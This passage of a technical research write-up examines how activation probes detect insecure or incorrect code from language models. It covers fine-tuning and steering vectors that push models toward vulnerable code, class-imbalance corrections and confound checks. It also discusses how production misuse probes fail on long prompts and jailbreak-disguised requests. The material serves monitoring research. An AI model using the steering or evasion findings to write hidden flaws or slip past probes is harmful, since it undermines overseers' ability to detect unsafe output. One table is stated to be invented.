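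If the original model wrote the secure programs, it assigns high probability to them but not to the insecure ones. The two classes may also look different. In an example from Betley and colleagues' training set, the answer consists only of code, so a tuned model may leave out the comments and explanations that the original would add. Taking both classes from the tuned model removes most of these differences, even though the original model still processes the programs.

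Re-reading the tuned model's programs has an advantage over re-reading human-written code, because the programs should be closer to what the original model might write. The tuned model started as a copy of the original and probably still shares much of its style. Computing the programs' log-probability under the original model is an easy way to measure how close they are.

### Moving the probe between models

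The remaining option is to train the probe on matched pairs from the fine-tuned model, where insecure code is plentiful, and then test it on the few natural examples of insecure code from the original model.

Whether this works depends on what tuning did to the hidden states. Suppose it rotated them by a matrix R and shifted them by a vector c:

h′ = Rh + c

The shift adds the same amount, w·c, to every score, which makes the old threshold wrong but leaves the AUC unchanged. A rotation does more damage because the information now lies along Rw, while the probe still projects onto w. A probe along Rw would recover the original scores, since (Rw)·(Rh) = w·h, but a researcher who tried only the old probe might conclude that the information was gone.

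Leask and Al Moubayed studied why probes sometimes transfer badly from a base model to its tuned version. They rewrote a probe's direction as a weighted sum of as few as ten of the model's own activations, with no loss of performance. In this form, rotating, shifting or stretching the whole activation space doesn't affect the probe. They found that such transformations sometimes partly explain poor transfer, and that the hidden states had changed less than other methods suggested. A failed transfer is therefore only weak evidence that tuning created a new signal.

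Probes for simple facts often transfer from a model to a fine-tuned version of it without any correction. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) trained probes on the base version of Mistral 7B to tell true statements from false ones, then applied them to the version tuned to follow instructions. On four sets of statements, their accuracy ranged from 0.2 percentage points below to 4.7 points above that of probes trained on the tuned version itself. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) found that a probe from a Llama 2 chat model was about 5 points more accurate on a fine-tuned copy than on the original.

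More complicated behaviour may not transfer so well. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) tested whether probes for ordinary kinds of truth also detect sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. Probes generalized between the two substantially better in base models than in chat models, so chat training seems to have made the two signals less similar. Fine-tuning on insecure code could have a similar effect, for example by making the model represent careless flaws differently from flaws that fit its new persona. None of these studies tested security.

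If a probe trained on the tuned model's pairs correctly ranks the original model's natural flaws within each task, that would be strong evidence that the signal existed before the tuning and that flaws from a tuned model can stand in for natural ones. I expect this to work best for recognition signals and to have little chance with forecasts, because tuning changes what the model is about to write.

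### Steering towards insecure code

Steering changes the hidden states without any training. The researcher picks a layer and adds a fixed vector v to its hidden state at every token:

h′ = h + αv

The magnitude of α sets the steering strength, and its sign sets which way the model is steered. Wendlinger and colleagues used the security direction described earlier, so a positive α should make the code more secure and a negative α less secure.

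They built the vector from a multiple-choice task. They gave the model a secure and an insecure snippet labelled A and B, and compared its hidden states after the secure snippet's letter with those after the insecure snippet's letter. Adding or subtracting the vector in Llama 3.1 8B changed many of the model's choices, and subtracting had the larger effect. They take this as evidence that it's easier to steer a model towards vulnerable code than towards secure code.

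Choosing a snippet isn't the same as writing one, though. The asymmetry could also arise simply because the model mostly picked the secure snippet to begin with, which would leave more choices that could switch to insecure than to secure.

Six models also wrote code for the 91 prompts in the CodeGuard+ benchmark. The yield of working but insecure code is the share of programs that worked minus the share that both worked and were secure.

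| Model | No steering | Steered towards insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 35.9% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 27.5% | 33.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 27.5% | 33.3% |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.9% | 20.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.2% | 25.8% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 26.0% | 23.3% |

Steering increased the amount of insecure code from three models by about as much as drawing a quarter more samples would have. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering with random vectors of the same length as the insecure direction gave a yield of 26.6%, slightly more than the insecure direction did. Doubling the steering strength raised that model's yield to 28.7%, but tripling it lowered the yield to 27.6% as more programs broke.

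The asymmetry wasn't consistent here either. Steering towards insecurity had the larger effect on the share of programs that were both working and secure in two of the six models. It had the larger effect in four when Wendlinger and colleagues judged distinct programs that compiled only on whether they were secure, not on whether they worked.

For a probe, the danger is that the researcher has added the answer to the input. If only the insecure programs come from steered runs, and the researcher records the hidden states during those runs, a linear probe computes

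score = w·h + b + α(w·v)

The last term is the same for every steered example, whatever the code looks like. Training can push the classes arbitrarily far apart by pointing w along v, and the probe then recovers the vector that the researcher added. Wendlinger and colleagues steer at every token, including those in the prompt, so such a probe would work before the model had written any code.

The layers below the steered one are a useful comparison because information flows upwards through the model, so their hidden states depend only on the tokens. A probe that does well there must be using the text. If the AUC jumps at the steered layer and stays high in later layers, the probe is almost certainly detecting the steering vector v.

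Two remedies for tuned models also apply to steering. The researcher can steer both classes by the same amount and pair the secure programs with the insecure ones, so that the added term cancels. Or the researcher can collect the activations again by running the model on all the programs without steering. With either remedy, the insecure programs will still tend to contain the flaws that v encourages. A probe trained on them may therefore point along v again, and treating this as independent confirmation of the security direction would be circular.

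## Training on a few natural examples instead of balancing the classes

A probe may not need equal numbers of insecure and secure programs to train on. A researcher with ten natural insecure programs and thousands of secure ones can train on all of them, instead of sampling more programs, altering the prompt or changing the model to bring the numbers closer. This avoids the artefacts that elicitation adds.

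### Ten positive examples and thousands of negative ones

Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested this approach on two tasks outside programming: detecting spam from Gemma-2-9b's hidden states as it processed emails, and detecting dishonest answers by Llama-3.3-70B on MASK. MASK is a benchmark that first establishes what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. They kept only examples where the model knew the right answer, so that a probe wouldn't fail just because the model was mistaken.

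Each probe's training set had up to 150 positive examples (spam or dishonest answers). The balanced sets had an equal number of negatives, and the unbalanced ones had 1,750 negatives for spam or 340 for honesty. The table shows how much the extra negatives helped, averaged over the five best probes. The last column is the change in the share of positives caught at the threshold where 1% of negatives raise a false alarm.

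| Test data | Positives in training | Change in AUC | Change in share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam emails | 1–10 | +0.045 | +0.093 |
| Spam emails | 50–150 | 0.000 | +0.015 |
| Honesty | 1–10 | +0.055 | +0.034 |
| Honesty | 50–150 | +0.007 | +0.041 |
| Spam text messages | 1–10 | +0.012 | −0.031 |
| Spam text messages | 50–150 | −0.011 | −0.059 |

Extra negatives helped most when positives were scarce. The benefit didn't clearly carry over to text messages, perhaps because all the negatives were emails. Similarly, the benefit of adding secure programs from a single benchmark could fail to carry over to other kinds of code.

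When training the linear probes, Tyagi and Heimersheim gave errors on positives more weight, so that both classes counted equally in total. For these probes, the experiment compares discarding negatives with keeping them at less weight each. It doesn't show that a probe needs no correction for class imbalance.

They also had GPT-4o-mini write new spam emails based on one to ten real ones. Doubling the positives this way raised the AUC by 0.026 and the share caught by 0.104, about as much as doubling the number of real examples. Performance fell with ten or twenty times as many positives, and they suspect that the probes had begun to learn GPT-4o-mini's style. Only the positives had synthetic versions, so a probe could use that style to identify them. Someone using this method for code should generate variants of both the secure and the insecure programs and run the tests on every variant,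 because a rewrite can remove a flaw or break the program.

In a comparison of Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, though on text messages the 1.7-billion-parameter model sometimes beat the 4-billion one.

### Why the class ratio shifts only the intercept

A logistic probe models the log-odds that a program is insecure:

ln[P(insecure | h) / P(secure | h)] = w·h + b

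Suppose a researcher keeps a share s₁ of the insecure programs and a share s₀ of the secure ones, choosing at random within each class. This multiplies the odds by s₁/s₀ for every hidden state h, so in the sample

log-odds = w·h + b + ln(s₁/s₀)

The weights w stay the same and only the intercept b changes. Prentice and Pyke (1979), in *Logistic Disease Incidence Models and Case-Control Studies*, proved that ordinary logistic regression on such a sample estimates the weights correctly. Epidemiologists rely on this result when they compare patients who have a rare disease with a similar number of healthy people.

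King and Zeng (2001), in *Logistic Regression in Rare Events Data*, give the correction for the intercept. If the insecure share is τ in the population and y in the sample,

b = b_sample − ln[((1 − τ)/τ) × (y/(1 − y))]

With balanced training data and a true insecure share, τ, of 5%, the researcher subtracts ln 19, or about 2.94, from the probe's intercept. This lowers a program's predicted chance of being insecure from 90% to 32%, for example. *On the Semi-Parametric Efficiency of Logistic Regression under Case-Control Sampling* (Breslow, Robins and Wellner, 2000) explains that the intercept can't be estimated from a sample chosen by class. The researcher therefore has to get τ from elsewhere, such as by labelling a random batch of the model's programs.

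Subtracting the same number from every score leaves the AUC unchanged. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review of methods for unbalanced data, describes medical results that fit this. In a study of 1,566 clinical prediction models, duplicating rare cases or discarding common ones generally didn't raise the AUC and made the predicted risks too high.

Extra negatives can still help because they make the estimated weights more precise. With n₁ positives and n₀ negatives, the variance of the difference between the class averages is proportional to 1/n₁ + 1/n₀. For ten positives, this is 0.20 with ten negatives, 0.12 with fifty, and just over 0.10 with 1,750. King and Zeng advise collecting no more than about two to five negatives per positive if negatives cost money, and as many as possible if they are free. Secure programs take almost no extra work to collect, because the search for insecure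 ones produces them anyway. They probably also help a probe learn how the hidden state varies among ordinary programs, since twenty examples are too few to learn this from when the hidden state has thousands of dimensions.

The proof assumes that the log-odds are a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries. If they aren't, the class ratio can affect the weights too, as *Local case-control sampling* (2013) points out. *Asymptotic Inference for Infinitely Imbalanced Logistic Regression* (Goldman and Zhang, 2022) builds on an earlier result for the extreme case with unlimited negatives and few positives, where the weights depend on the positives only through their average. If half the insecure programs contain SQL injection and half use a weak hash function, the weights would reflect a mixture that may resemble neither flaw. Training a separate probe for each weakness avoids this but leaves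 fewer examples for each probe.

### Why the correction fails for elicited examples

The intercept correction works only if the examples of each class are a random sample of that class. King and Zeng illustrate this with a study that compares liver cancer patients from a local hospital with a random selection of Americans without the disease. The patients also sought care and got the right tests, so a model trained on this data could learn to predict who goes to the doctor.

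Elicited examples cause the same problem. Write p_nat for the distribution of hidden states over natural insecure programs, p_el for the distribution over elicited ones, and p_sec for the distribution over secure ones. Apart from a constant, a probe trained on elicited and secure programs learns

ln(p_el / p_sec) = ln(p_nat / p_sec) + ln(p_el / p_nat)

The researcher wants ln(p_nat / p_sec). The other term, ln(p_el / p_nat), is the collection artefact, and it differs from program to program. Reweighting the classes adds the same constant to every score, so it can't remove the artefact. Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, found a similar limit with ordinary tabular data. The intercept correction repaired probabilities after removing common examples, but not after adding synthetic rare ones, which changed what the rare class looked like.

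For the cancer study, King and Zeng suggest choosing the healthy group from people who took the same test. For code, this would mean taking the secure programs from the same altered prompt, temperature or model as the insecure ones. This makes the comparison fair, but the result applies only to programs written under those conditions.

Natural examples can fail the condition too. The flaws CodeQL finds aren't a random sample of a model's flaws, and a dataset limited to tasks with mixed results leaves out the mistakes the model always makes.

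### Precision when insecure code is rare

Precision is the share of a detector's alarms that are correct. If a share r of programs is insecure,

precision = (r × share caught) / (r × share caught + (1 − r) × false alarm rate)

The table applies this to a probe that catches 80% of flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of secure programs.

| Insecure share | Precision | False alarms per flaw caught |
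|---|---|---|
| 50% | 89% | 0.1 |
| 13% | 54% | 0.8 |
| 5% | 30% | 2.4 |
| 1% | 7% | 12.4 |

The probe's AUC is the same in every row. Its 89% precision on balanced data is therefore a poor guide to its precision on code from an assistant whose programs are 5% insecure. Even the best of the newest flagship models wrote working but insecure code in 13% of attempts on CWEval. Those tasks make flaws more likely, so the rate in everyday programming is probably lower.

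Real detectors show the same gap. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector with an AUC of 0.879. When attacks made up 2% of cases and the threshold was set to catch about 80% of them, the detector raised 12.2 false alarms for every real attack it caught.

*Toward Realistic Evaluations of Just-In-Time Vulnerability Prediction* (Nguyen, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) tested tools that flag risky changes to a project's code. On a nearly balanced set of changes to the Linux kernel, the tools had an average area under the precision-recall curve of 0.805. On the full history, which has 217 safe changes for each vulnerable one, the average fell to 0.016. Much of the drop comes from the change in class balance, since random guessing scores about 0.53 on the first set and 0.005 on the second. The safe examples also differed. Those in the nearly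 balanced set were all vulnerability fixes, while those in the full history also included changes unrelated to security.

A probe trained on matched pairs could have the same problem, because most of the secure code it is used on won't resemble the secure half of any pair. Its false alarm rate on that code could be higher or lower than in the tests, so the researcher has to measure it on ordinary programs.

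When flaws are rare, the share a probe catches at a low false alarm rate is more useful to know than its AUC. If 5% of programs are insecure and the probe catches 80% of them, its false alarm rate must be below 4.2% for most alarms to be correct, and below 0.5% for 90% to be correct. Probes with a high AUC may fall well short of this performance. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) reports that its best probe for flagging conversations that could lead to serious harm caught 43% of them at a 1% false alarm rate. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) reports a monitor with an AUC of 0.957 that caught 64% of cases at a threshold meant to limit false alarms to 5%.

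The researcher can set the threshold using only ordinary secure programs. For a false alarm rate of 1%, they can score 1,000 of these programs and choose the value that only ten exceed.

### How few examples are too few

Di Cicco tried to study how hidden states change when a model repairs its own code, but got only 20 successful repairs, which is at the lower limit for training on natural examples. The model initially failed 266 of the 444 problems. For each failure, it received its code and the error message and had up to four attempts to repair it. The first attempt fixed 14 problems, and later attempts fixed six more.

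Di Cicco judged 14 successes and 252 failures too few for a 2,560-dimensional hidden state and drew no conclusion about repairs. The signal might not exist, or the data might be too scarce to reveal it. A probe would have fitted the training data perfectly either way, because a linear classifier can separate almost any 266 points in 2,560 dimensions, even with random labels. Testing the probe would also have been difficult. With these counts, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.08, so 0.6 would be hard to distinguish from chance.

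Tyagi and Heimersheim had fewer positives than this in many of their tests. The important difference is probably the strength of the signal, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose the hidden states vary equally in 50 independent directions, the class averages are Δ standard deviations apart, and secure examples are unlimited. The best possible AUC is then Φ(Δ/√2), by the formula used earlier for tuned models. A probe that uses the difference between the class averages, estimated from n insecure examples, reaches about

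AUC ≈ Φ(Δ² / √(2(Δ² + 50/n)))

| Insecure examples | Best possible AUC 0.65 | Best possible AUC 0.76 | Best possible AUC 0.98 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.93 |
| 14 | 0.54 | 0.63 | 0.96 |
| 50 | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 150 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.98 |

Five examples are nearly enough when the signal is strong, but a weak signal needs hundreds. If all 2,560 directions varied equally, 14 examples at the middle signal strength would give an AUC of only 0.52. Real hidden states vary much more in some directions than in others, so the actual AUC should be higher.

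Code security looks more like the weak signal. The best linear probe that Melo and colleagues trained on single functions falls in the first column, and a small neural network did no better, with an AUC of 0.635 to 0.644. Spam is much easier to detect, so Tyagi and Heimersheim's results with ten or fewer positives may not carry over to code security. Comparing programs written for the same task should help, because it removes much of the variation that hides the signal. Comparing vulnerable functions with their repaired versions helped Melo and colleagues in the same way.

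### Weighting, discarding and mixing

Discarding secure programs is the simplest way to balance the classes, but usually the worst, because it throws away data you already have. Giving the insecure programs more weight in training balances the classes without losing any data. The right weight is less clear. *Thumb on the Scale* (2025), which retrained the last layer of image classifiers, found that the best weight depends on both the class ratio and the number of examples relative to the number of dimensions.

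Weighting also improves on the earlier method of taking equal numbers from each task. For a task with 95 secure and 5 insecure programs, that method keeps five of each. Weighting keeps all 100 and gives each class the same total weight within the task. Knowing the task still doesn't help a probe predict the class, and the variance of the estimated difference between the classes falls by almost half, from 1/5 + 1/5 = 0.40 to 1/95 + 1/5 = 0.21.

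None of these remedies adds information about insecure code. *An Empirical Study of the Imbalance Issue in Software Vulnerability Detection* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared seven of them on nine sets of C functions, one of which had 297 secure functions for every vulnerable one. Some improved precision and others increased the share of flaws caught, but none did best on every measure. Moving the threshold also trades precision against the share of flaws caught. Nguyen and colleagues tried five remedies on their realistic data, and none helped.

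Elicited examples add information but also artefacts, which a few natural examples can help offset. In the trivia experiments on forced answers, *testing few shot coup probes* replaced up to 30 forced examples with answers the model had given by itself. These natural answers made up at most 6.4% of the training set, but the AUC rose modestly in every case where the probe wasn't already perfect.

McKenzie and colleagues trained a probe on conversations written by GPT-4o, then trained it further on a small number of examples from the kind of data it would be tested on. Even 32 of these examples improved the probe, and the synthetic data still helped when they had 256. This is encouraging for code, but half of the 32 were positives, and a researcher may have fewer than sixteen natural examples of insecure code.

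When natural and elicited examples are mixed in one training set, the natural ones need extra weight, or the elicited ones will largely determine what the probe learns. With 10 natural and 300 elicited insecure programs, weighting each natural one 30 times as heavily gives the two groups equal influence, but the 310 programs then provide only about as much precision as 39 equally weighted ones. The extra weight is worthwhile if the elicited programs differ a good deal from the natural ones, but it mostly adds noise if they are nearly the same.

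The examples should also cover many kinds of flaw. *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) trained probes for three concepts, each covering several kinds of conversation. For all three concepts, 7 to 11 synthetic examples of a typical kind gave half of the possible improvement on that kind. But the concepts differed in how well a probe trained on one kind worked on the others, with an AUC of 0.98 for high-stakes situations and 0.80 for whether a reply followed instructions.

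Weakness types may be more like the kinds of instruction-following, since a missing path check and a weak hash function have little in common. In that case, ten examples of each of 20 weaknesses would be better than 200 examples of one. Before collecting more data, a researcher can check this by training a probe on one weakness and testing it on the others.

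## Tests that show what a probe has learned

A probe with an AUC of 0.8 may be detecting vulnerabilities, long functions or prompts that asked for insecure code. Researchers can narrow down the explanations by trying to match the score with a classifier that doesn't use hidden states, removing a suspected confound from the hidden states, or testing the probe on examples that lack the confound. They can also change the hidden states and see whether the model writes different code.

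### Baselines without hidden states

The easiest check is to predict the same labels from simpler features of the code. In *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*, Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) took 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions from before and after a security fix, and trained linear probes on the average hidden states of 67 models. They compared the probes with two baselines: a text classifier that counts code tokens and gives rare ones more weight, and a rule that labels the shorter function vulnerable. The table shows how often each method ranked the vulnerable function above its repaired version.

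| Pairs | Probes | Text classifier | Shorter function |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 76–83% | 73% | 88% |
| 564 with lengths within 5% | 72–83% (median 78%) | 64% | About 50% |
| 125 where the fix removed code | 41–64% (median 55%) | 45% | 0% |

Fixes usually add code, so the length rule beats every probe on the full set. When the two functions are about equally long, the typical probe does much better than both baselines, so it must use something besides length and token counts. But a probe that detected the flaw itself should also work when the fix removed code, and the probes are close to chance on those pairs. They probably detect the kind of code that fixes add, such as a bounds check. This has some use, since for many weaknesses the vulnerability is a missing check, but it covers only some flaws. Cichoń and Dmitruk trained their probes on all pairs, where this shortcut works. Probes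 trained only on pairs of equal length might do better on the third row.

The model computes its hidden states from the text, so a powerful enough text classifier could in principle match any probe. Beating a text classifier therefore shows only that the probe's information isn't easy to get from the text, and researchers should make the classifier as strong as they can.

The model's token probabilities are another baseline. Miglani and colleagues found that their correctness probe on DiffuCoder had an AUC of 0.842 within tasks, while the best confidence score had 0.838. They had only 19 tasks with mixed results, and they picked the probe's layer using the same scores they report, which slightly favours the probe. The comparison gives little evidence that the hidden states add anything to the token probabilities.

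For security, the comparison of vulnerable and repaired code by Melo, Reis and colleagues comes closest to this baseline. Either total log-probability or perplexity alone would rank their human-written pairs about as well as many probes do, although length probably explains much of the result for total log-probability. A fair comparison would test the probes and these measures on the same pairs.

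### Regressing out a confound

A baseline shows that a confound could explain a probe's score. To find out how much of the score survives without it, a researcher can remove the confound from the hidden states. Di Cicco did this with prompt length, for the probe that predicts from the last prompt token whether code will pass its tests. For each of the 2,560 entries of the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line to the training problems:

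h_j = a_j + c_j × L + r_j

Here h_j is entry j of the hidden state, L is the number of tokens in the prompt, and a_j and c_j are the line's intercept and slope. The residual r_j is the part of the entry that the line doesn't predict. Di Cicco fitted the lines only to the training problems, so the test problems don't influence the correction. He then subtracted the lines' predictions from the hidden states for both the training and test problems, and trained a new probe on the residuals. He repeated the whole procedure on 50 random splits, choosing the layer using only the training set each time.

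The AUC fell from 0.881 to 0.842, still well above the 0.657 for prompt length alone.

Fitting a straight line removes only the linear effect of length, so the residuals could still depend on, say, the square of length. But three more flexible classifiers that used only length also reached an AUC of at most 0.657, so any remaining effect of length could not by itself produce an AUC of 0.842.

The drop of 0.039 doesn't measure how much the first probe relied on length, because longer problems may also be harder, and removing length would then remove some information about difficulty too. Much of the information about difficulty probably remains. The benchmark grades its problems as easy, medium or hard, so a baseline that uses only this grade would be a more demanding test than length.

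The same procedure can remove temperature or log-probability from the hidden states of finished code. The researcher fits

h_j = a_j + c_j × T + d_j × ℓ + r_j

where T is the sampling temperature and ℓ is the program's average token log-probability, computed at temperature 1 for every program and without the flawed lines. Take an invented example with temperature alone. Suppose the line for one entry is 0.2 + 0.5T. An insecure program sampled at T = 2 has the value 1.5 and a secure one sampled at T = 1 has 0.9. The line predicts 1.2 and 0.7, which leaves residuals of 0.3 and 0.2. Temperature accounted for most of the original difference of 0.6.

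This regression works only if both classes include programs from several temperatures. If every insecure program comes from T = 2 and every secure one from T = 1, the fitted line passes through the average of each class. The residuals then have the same average in both classes, so the regression has removed any effect of the flaw on the averages along with the effect of temperature. A linear probe would do no better than chance, even if the original hidden states contained a strong security signal. Regression therefore can't separate the two effects when the researcher changed the settings, altered the prompt or used a tuned model for the insecure class only.

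Melo and colleagues regressed out length for a security probe, and the best AUC for classifying single functions stayed between 0.64 and 0.66 across their eight models. The same check matters more for their much higher pair-ranking score, 87 to 88%, because Cichoń and Dmitruk's length rule ranks similar pairs so well. In Melo and colleagues' main dataset, the vulnerable functions are 20% longer on average, so a shortcut based on length might run in the opposite direction from that rule.

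### Pairs that differ only in the fault

A researcher can build pairs of programs that differ very little, instead of correcting for differences afterward. Ribeiro and colleagues took correct programs and applied one of 20 small edits, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b` or deleting a statement. They kept the edited programs that failed their tests, 27,928 from the benchmark BigCodeBench and 4,566 from HumanEval, and used the pairs of correct and edited programs to find a direction for correctness.

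They then tested whether the direction ranked a correct program above its edited copy, where guessing succeeds half the time. They also tested whether it picked the correct program from four separate candidates for a task, where guessing succeeds a quarter of the time. For comparison, they fitted directions to pairs in which the incorrect program was a model's own failed attempt.

| Benchmark | Edited pairs: ranking new edited pairs | Edited pairs: picking from four | Failed attempts: picking from four |
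|---|---|---|---|
| BigCodeBench | 83.3% | 19.6% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval | 71.6% | 47.6% | 52.8% |

The cleaner training data produced a direction that was useless for choosing between real programs on BigCodeBench. This was partly because the layer that worked best for edited pairs worked poorly for the benchmark's candidate programs. Choosing the layer using those candidates raised the result from 19.6% to 32.9%, still far below 56.7%. Ribeiro and colleagues conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy is a different ability from judging independent attempts.

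The gap may also arise because, in the pairs with failed attempts, the correct program is the benchmark's reference solution and the incorrect one comes from a model. A direction fitted to these pairs could partly detect who wrote the code, which would help whenever the correct candidate is also a reference solution. A direction fitted to edited pairs couldn't rely on this difference. However, the 19.6% barely changed when Ribeiro and colleagues added faulty programs that a model had rewritten, which counts somewhat against this explanation.

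Computing the direction by subtracting the class averages usually worked better than taking the main axis of variation among the pair differences. The best place to read the hidden state depended on the benchmark. With the failed-attempt pairs and a neutral prompt, averaging over the response picked the right BigCodeBench program 71 to 77% of the time, compared with 48 to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token was better, at 65 to 75% compared with 50 to 64%. A weak result from a single token position is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks a signal.

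Miglani and colleagues used stricter pairs, in which both the passing and the failing programs had a small edit of the same kind, such as `<` changed to `<=`. This meant the probe couldn't succeed just by detecting that the code had been edited. The AUC for DiffuCoder was 0.670 on 392 edited programs from one benchmark and 0.692 on 334 from another. These scores are modest, but style can explain very little of them.

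Security fixes in public repositories also come as before-and-after pairs, but Melo and colleagues point out that their direction may partly reflect code changes in general. To test this they would need pairs from ordinary clean-up work, and the C++ collection they cite has only 16 examples. A researcher could avoid this shortage by taking a secure program that the model wrote, deleting the path check from one copy and a harmless log message from another, and confirming with tests that both copies work and only the first is vulnerable. If the probe gives the first copy a higher score, it isn't just responding to a missing line. Given the BigCodeBench result, such pairs are better for testing a probe than for training one.

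### Testing on examples collected another way

The most direct test for a collection artefact is to train a probe on examples from one collection method and test it on examples from another. The results form a table with a row for each training method and a column for each test method, with natural examples in the last column. **All the numbers in this table are invented.** Each is an AUC computed within tasks that the probe did not see in training.

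| Trained on | High temperature | Instruction to write a flaw | Fine-tuned model | Natural examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High temperature | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Instruction to write a flaw | 0.52 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Fine-tuned model | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Natural examples | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

The probe trained on instructed flaws is nearly perfect on its own kind of data and at chance on every other kind, so it has almost certainly learned to detect the instruction. The instructed flaws themselves can be detected, since the probe trained on natural examples scores 0.63 on them. The fine-tuned model's code looks like a good substitute for natural data, because the probe trained on it scores 0.69 on natural examples, close to the natural probe's 0.71. The high-temperature probe scores 0.13 lower on natural examples than on high-temperature ones, so it relies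 partly on something specific to high-temperature text, but it still finds natural flaws.

A probe can also fail outside its own column because the flaws there are different. If high temperature mostly produces weak hash functions and the instruction mostly produces SQL injection, each probe may fail on the other's data. Every column should therefore contain the same weakness types in similar proportions. Good scores in two elicited columns can also come from a shared artefact, such as improbable text, so the last column matters most, though it will usually have the fewest examples. With 20 insecure and 20 secure programs, an AUC near 0.7 has a standard error of about 0.08, which is too large to distinguish 0.67 from 0.71.

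No published study seems to have filled in such a table for insecure code. Ribeiro and colleagues come close for correctness. Directions fitted to failed attempts on two other task collections picked the correct BigCodeBench program 35% and 22% of the time on average, while directions fitted to BigCodeBench itself did so 57% of the time.

The best evidence that probes work less well when the data change comes from misuse detection at Google. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes to flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They set each probe's threshold using short prompts, then tested the probe on long prompts in which the request appeared beside or between whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens.

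| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Learned weight for each token | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Learned weights, long prompts in training | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Highest average over ten neighbouring tokens | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Highest single-token scores, 20 sets of weights | 9.5% | 0.0% | 82.1% |

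Averaging token scores over a long prompt can hide a harmful request, so the linear probe's collapse doesn't show that it learned an artefact. Suppose each of the 100 tokens in a harmful request scores 5 and every other token scores −1. In a 200-token prompt the average is 2, but in a 900,000-token prompt it is almost exactly −1, the same as for a harmless prompt. Taking the highest single score instead can produce false positives, because in a million harmless tokens there are many chances for one to score high.

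The same could happen to a security probe trained on short functions and used on long files, since one unsafe call has little effect on an average over thousands of tokens. A transfer table should therefore keep program length similar across columns or test length separately. Besides having trouble with long prompts, the linear probe missed 70% of attacks disguised with known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safeguards), and no one probe was best on every kind of data. Training on long prompts fixed the length problem but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

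### Steering along the probe's direction

These checks test what a probe can read. To test whether the model uses the same information, a researcher can add the probe's direction to the hidden states as the model writes code, then count the insecure programs. The researcher also needs to try random vectors of the same length, because any large change to the hidden states can affect the output, and to run functional tests, because broken code may trigger fewer security warnings.

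If intervening with the probe's direction changed the share of working but insecure programs, and intervening with random vectors did not, that would be evidence that the model's later computation responds to the probe's direction. It wouldn't prove that the probe detects security, because a direction for short code could also make programs less secure by making the model leave out checks. It also wouldn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes, or that the model intends to write a flaw.

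A failed intervention is also hard to interpret. Miglani and colleagues steered DiffuCoder along its correctness direction on 30 tasks. The model solved 15 without steering, 14 when steered towards correct code and 5 when steered towards incorrect code. With random vectors, it solved 14 or 15. The direction clearly matters, since steering towards incorrect code did far more harm than a random vector, but steering towards correct code didn't help the model solve more tasks. One explanation they offer is that different bugs need different repairs, which a single direction for "correct" can't supply. The same may be true of security flaws.

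*Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* compares what probes can detect with what affects the model's choice between a secure and an insecure answer. The paper ranks attention heads by how well a probe on each head's output separates secure from insecure code. It then switches off each of the 256 top-ranked heads in turn and measures how the model's preference changes. Ranking the heads by this change gives an almost unrelated order, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.02 for the five weakness types. Testing only the top 256 of 1,024 heads probably weakens the correlation somewhat, because these heads differ less in probe accuracy than the full set would.

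Steering gave mixed results. For cross-site scripting, CodeQL flagged 54.9% of programs without steering, 52.9% when the researchers steered the heads with the best probe accuracy, and 17.6% when they steered the heads with the largest effect on the model's preference. For unsafe data loading, both choices of heads worked about equally well, reducing the rate from 64.7% to 23.5% and 19.6%. Steering also often reduced functional correctness. For code injection, steering the influential heads reduced flagged programs from 51.0% to 33.3%, but correct programs fell from 25.5% to 9.8%. The researchers chose the settings on the same questions they used for testing, so these figures are closer to a best case than to what a new user should expect.

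All these interventions used the difference between the class averages. When the researchers steered with the probe's weights instead, the results were worse for every weakness type. Training sets a probe's weights to separate the classes, so they favour entries that vary little for other reasons, even if the classes differ more elsewhere. A direction that classifies code well can therefore be poor for changing it, and a researcher who steers only with the probe's weights may wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use the signal.

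### Which checks security probes have had

| Check | On security probes | On correctness or misuse probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | Cichoń and Dmitruk; Vu and colleagues | Earlier work on malicious requests |
| Length baseline or correction | Cichoń and Dmitruk; Melo and colleagues | Di Cicco |
| Token-probability baseline | None known | Miglani and colleagues |
| Temperature or log-probability regressed out | None known | None known |
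| Pairs that differ by a small edit | Human-written fixes only | Ribeiro and colleagues; Miglani and colleagues |
| Transfer between collection methods | None known | Ribeiro and colleagues, in part |
| Transfer to much longer inputs | None known | Kramár and colleagues |
| Steering with random vectors as a control | Wendlinger and colleagues | Miglani and colleagues |

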